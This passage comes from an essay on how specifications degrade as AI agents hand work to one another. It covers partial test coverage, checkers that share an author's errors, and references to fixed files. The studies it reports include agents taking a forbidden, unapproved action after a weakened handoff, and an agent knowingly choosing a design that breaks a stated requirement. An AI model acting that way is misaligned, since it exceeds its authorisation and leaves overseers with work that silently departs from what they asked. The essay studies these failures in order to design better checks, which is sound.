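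Different models had trouble with different moves, which suggests drawing the voters from several models. Pushkin and Abbé instead had the model predict eight moves ahead when votes disagreed and pooled predictions from neighbouring positions. This method solved 56 per cent of the 168-move puzzles. In a brief, one odd item can therefore be more dangerous than a hundred ordinary ones.

Nor can a vote recover what an earlier agent lost, since all the voters read the same damaged message.

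### Tests cover only part of a specification

A test compares an agent's work with a stated requirement, so it can reject a mistake that every agent makes. But *VReAct* (2026) points out that a fixed rule accepts any mistake it doesn't describe. Requirements without a test are therefore in the same position as Hintze's story and facts.

*TestSuiteBench* (2026) measured how much agents leave untested when they write the tests. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gave agents detailed specifications of 165 programs and asked for a full set of tests. They then ran the tests on faulty versions of each program, with one requirement violated in each version. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5 per cent of the faulty versions, and GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1 per cent. Both understood the specifications well, since the programs they wrote from them passed over 90 per cent of the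 reference tests. The agents' tests tended to leave out combinations of inputs. For example, one specification allowed a command to search several files, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test supplied only one.

Suppose tests perfectly protect 55 of the 100 billing items. The other 45 are still without selection, and at an error rate of 0.001 they have an even chance of lasting about 15 hops, compared with 7 for the whole brief without tests. Testing about half of the requirements therefore only about doubles the number of hops.

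Adding more test writers helps less than it would if their oversights were independent. When Egashira and colleagues combined the tests of three agents, 41 per cent of the faulty versions still went undetected, compared with the roughly 17 per cent expected if the agents had overlooked requirements independently. The tests also showed a weak tendency to catch less when the specification had more sections.

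Tests can err in the other direction too. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four agents built checks from written specifications. They missed a violation on 18 to 35 per cent of the tasks and rejected correct work on 15 to 27 per cent. Correct work thus passed somewhere between two and five times as often as faulty work. By the earlier formula for a faulty check, at an error rate of 1 per cent per item, the chance of ending up with an intact draft would fall to one half at about 110 to 170 items, even with unlimited drafts. (The figures come from software, not briefs, so this gives only the rough scale.)

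*SWE-Gate* (2026), by He, Wang and colleagues, examined whether agents' code repairs met requirements that the ordinary tests didn't cover. The agents received a fault to repair and a constraint on the repair, taken from the comments of real code reviewers, such as keeping an interface compatible with older programs. Of 644 repairs that passed the ordinary tests, 221 broke the constraint.

Correcting one failure can also cause another or leave one in place. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) followed agents that received a report of their errors. Only 15.4 per cent of the failing stages became fully correct within two revisions, and 20.9 per cent of successful individual repairs left another stated requirement unmet. A test that covers only the latest reported error would miss those unmet requirements.

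It also matters whether a check examines the message or the resulting action. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied handoffs in which an earlier agent had correctly found that some approval was missing. After the handoff, the text might still mention the approval, but only as a formality. Agents that acted on such damaged messages took the forbidden action in 85.2 per cent of runs. A prompt to check authorisation before acting cut this to 1.6 per cent, although 95.3 per cent of the messages were as damaged as before. Restoring the full description of the missing approval cut it to zero.

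Sun and colleagues told the acting agents to treat the handoff as authoritative, so the 85.2 per cent is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. Their comparison still shows why good final actions are weak evidence that a specification has survived. The next agent to receive the same message might not have the authorisation prompt.

### The checker needs the specification too

A checker can only compare work with the specification it has. If that specification was copied through the same chain, it contains the same errors, and the checker will reject a correct port number in favour of the wrong one. This is a version of Eigen's paradox, since accurate copying depends on a checker whose own instructions must first be copied accurately.

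Zietsman (2026) argues in *The Specification as Quality Gate* that without an outside specification, an AI reviewer checks code "against itself, not against intent", and may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. In the experiment reported in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), some of the planted defects contradicted requirements that existed only in a conversation. The researchers expected reviewers without access to the conversation to miss these defects, and treated a low detection rate as confirmation that the set-up worked.

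A checker can repeat the author's misreading even when it has the right text. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* warns that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can spread to all three. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents tested their own work, only 52.7 per cent of the stages that ended with passing self-tests also passed hidden tests. In 239 failed stages, the agent's tests had covered every stated criterion, and over half of these failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification.

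A separate reviewer that is given the original task does better than an agent checking its own work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models. In the best designs, a separate critic received the task specification and could run its own checks on the coding agent's work, which the agent then revised. This raised the success rate on command-line tasks by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and cost 13 to 25 per cent more. In the two designs with the largest gains, the critic also saw a record of the agent's steps. Rejecting an agent's first attempt and making it check its own work added 2.1 to 6.0 points and cost 60 to 76 per cent more. Further rounds of review or extra critics added at most 3.5 points.

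These gains are useful, but the check is far from perfect. The critic avoided the paradox only because Zhang and colleagues gave it the task directly. The first self-copying molecules had no separate original to be checked against. A company can store the original brief in a file that no agent may change, and let every checker read it.

### Passing a reference to the text

Once that file exists, agents can pass on its location rather than its text. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes a design of this kind. Each handoff lists references to fixed records, including the recipient's obligations, and no message can rewrite those records. The recipient looks them up and checks that their versions match before relying on an earlier decision.

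The length of the brief then doesn't affect copying errors, because the message contains one reference whether the file holds ten items or a thousand. Mistakes in a reference are also easier to notice, because a garbled file name usually matches no file, while a garbled port number still looks plausible.

Passing work through files isn't enough if agents pass on the wrong file. *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for running computer simulations, also passes work through files with a fixed structure. One agent turns the problem specification into a plan, and the next works from the plan without receiving the specification again, so anything the planner left out stays missing even if the plan is copied exactly.

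The same loss occurs whenever an agent rewrites a brief for a subtask. *SearchSwarm* tries to limit it by requiring the main agent to write as if to a new collaborator, and to explain why the subtask matters, what is uncertain and which approaches have failed. The main agent can still overlook some context, which a reference to the full brief covers if the subagent reads the relevant parts.

An agent may also read a requirement correctly and disregard it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that considered a design that met a requirement but chose a different design, which it called "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". Its program failed two of 69 tests.

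The study of code-review constraints allows a rough comparison between losing an instruction and failing to carry it out. When He and colleagues left the constraint out of the instructions, 45.4 per cent of GPT-5.5's otherwise successful repairs violated it. When they included it word for word, 29.5 per cent still did. Perfect transmission therefore prevented about a third of the violations. The other two thirds came from problems with understanding or obeying the text, or with finding a repair that satisfied it.

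Agents do much better with simple rules. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), an agent read a document that stated 16 rules once, then worked through up to 96 unrelated tasks. It obeyed the rules throughout without rereading them, while the record in its context window grew to about 140,000 tokens. The result suggests that an agent can keep following a rule through a long task if it can still see the original wording, though there were only seven trials and a program could check every rule by its form.

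### Whether this counts as selection

There is a good case for calling checks a form of selection. Faulty versions disappear and better ones continue, and the number of drafts or the accuracy of the check appears in the formulas where Eigen had the master's superiority. A check designed by someone can still count as selection, since experimenters also chose which hammerhead ribozymes to keep, and Hintze's software scored the controllers. A text can also undergo selection without copying itself. Hintze gives the example of bus schedules, which can't reproduce but which a program can improve by copying, varying and selecting them.

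However, a brief that passes a check usually has one successor, whereas Eigen's master sequence has a whole population of copies. One missed error can therefore permanently eliminate the correct version of the brief. Selection can also produce new information, while comparison with the original brief can only preserve what the brief already contains. The perfect block-catching controller was not in the ancestor or in any instruction, and it emerged because better controllers left descendants.

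That kind of comparison is closer to coronavirus proofreading than to selection, and both work only while the original is available. A vote is closer to von Neumann's restoring organ, and Meyerson and colleagues describe it as error correction. "Selection" fits best where finished work is tested by what it does, with the usual drawback that only what the tests check is protected. Proofreading would restore the ban on schema rollback because the original contains it, whereas tests of the finished migration would protect the ban only if one of them checked whether anybody had rolled back the schema.
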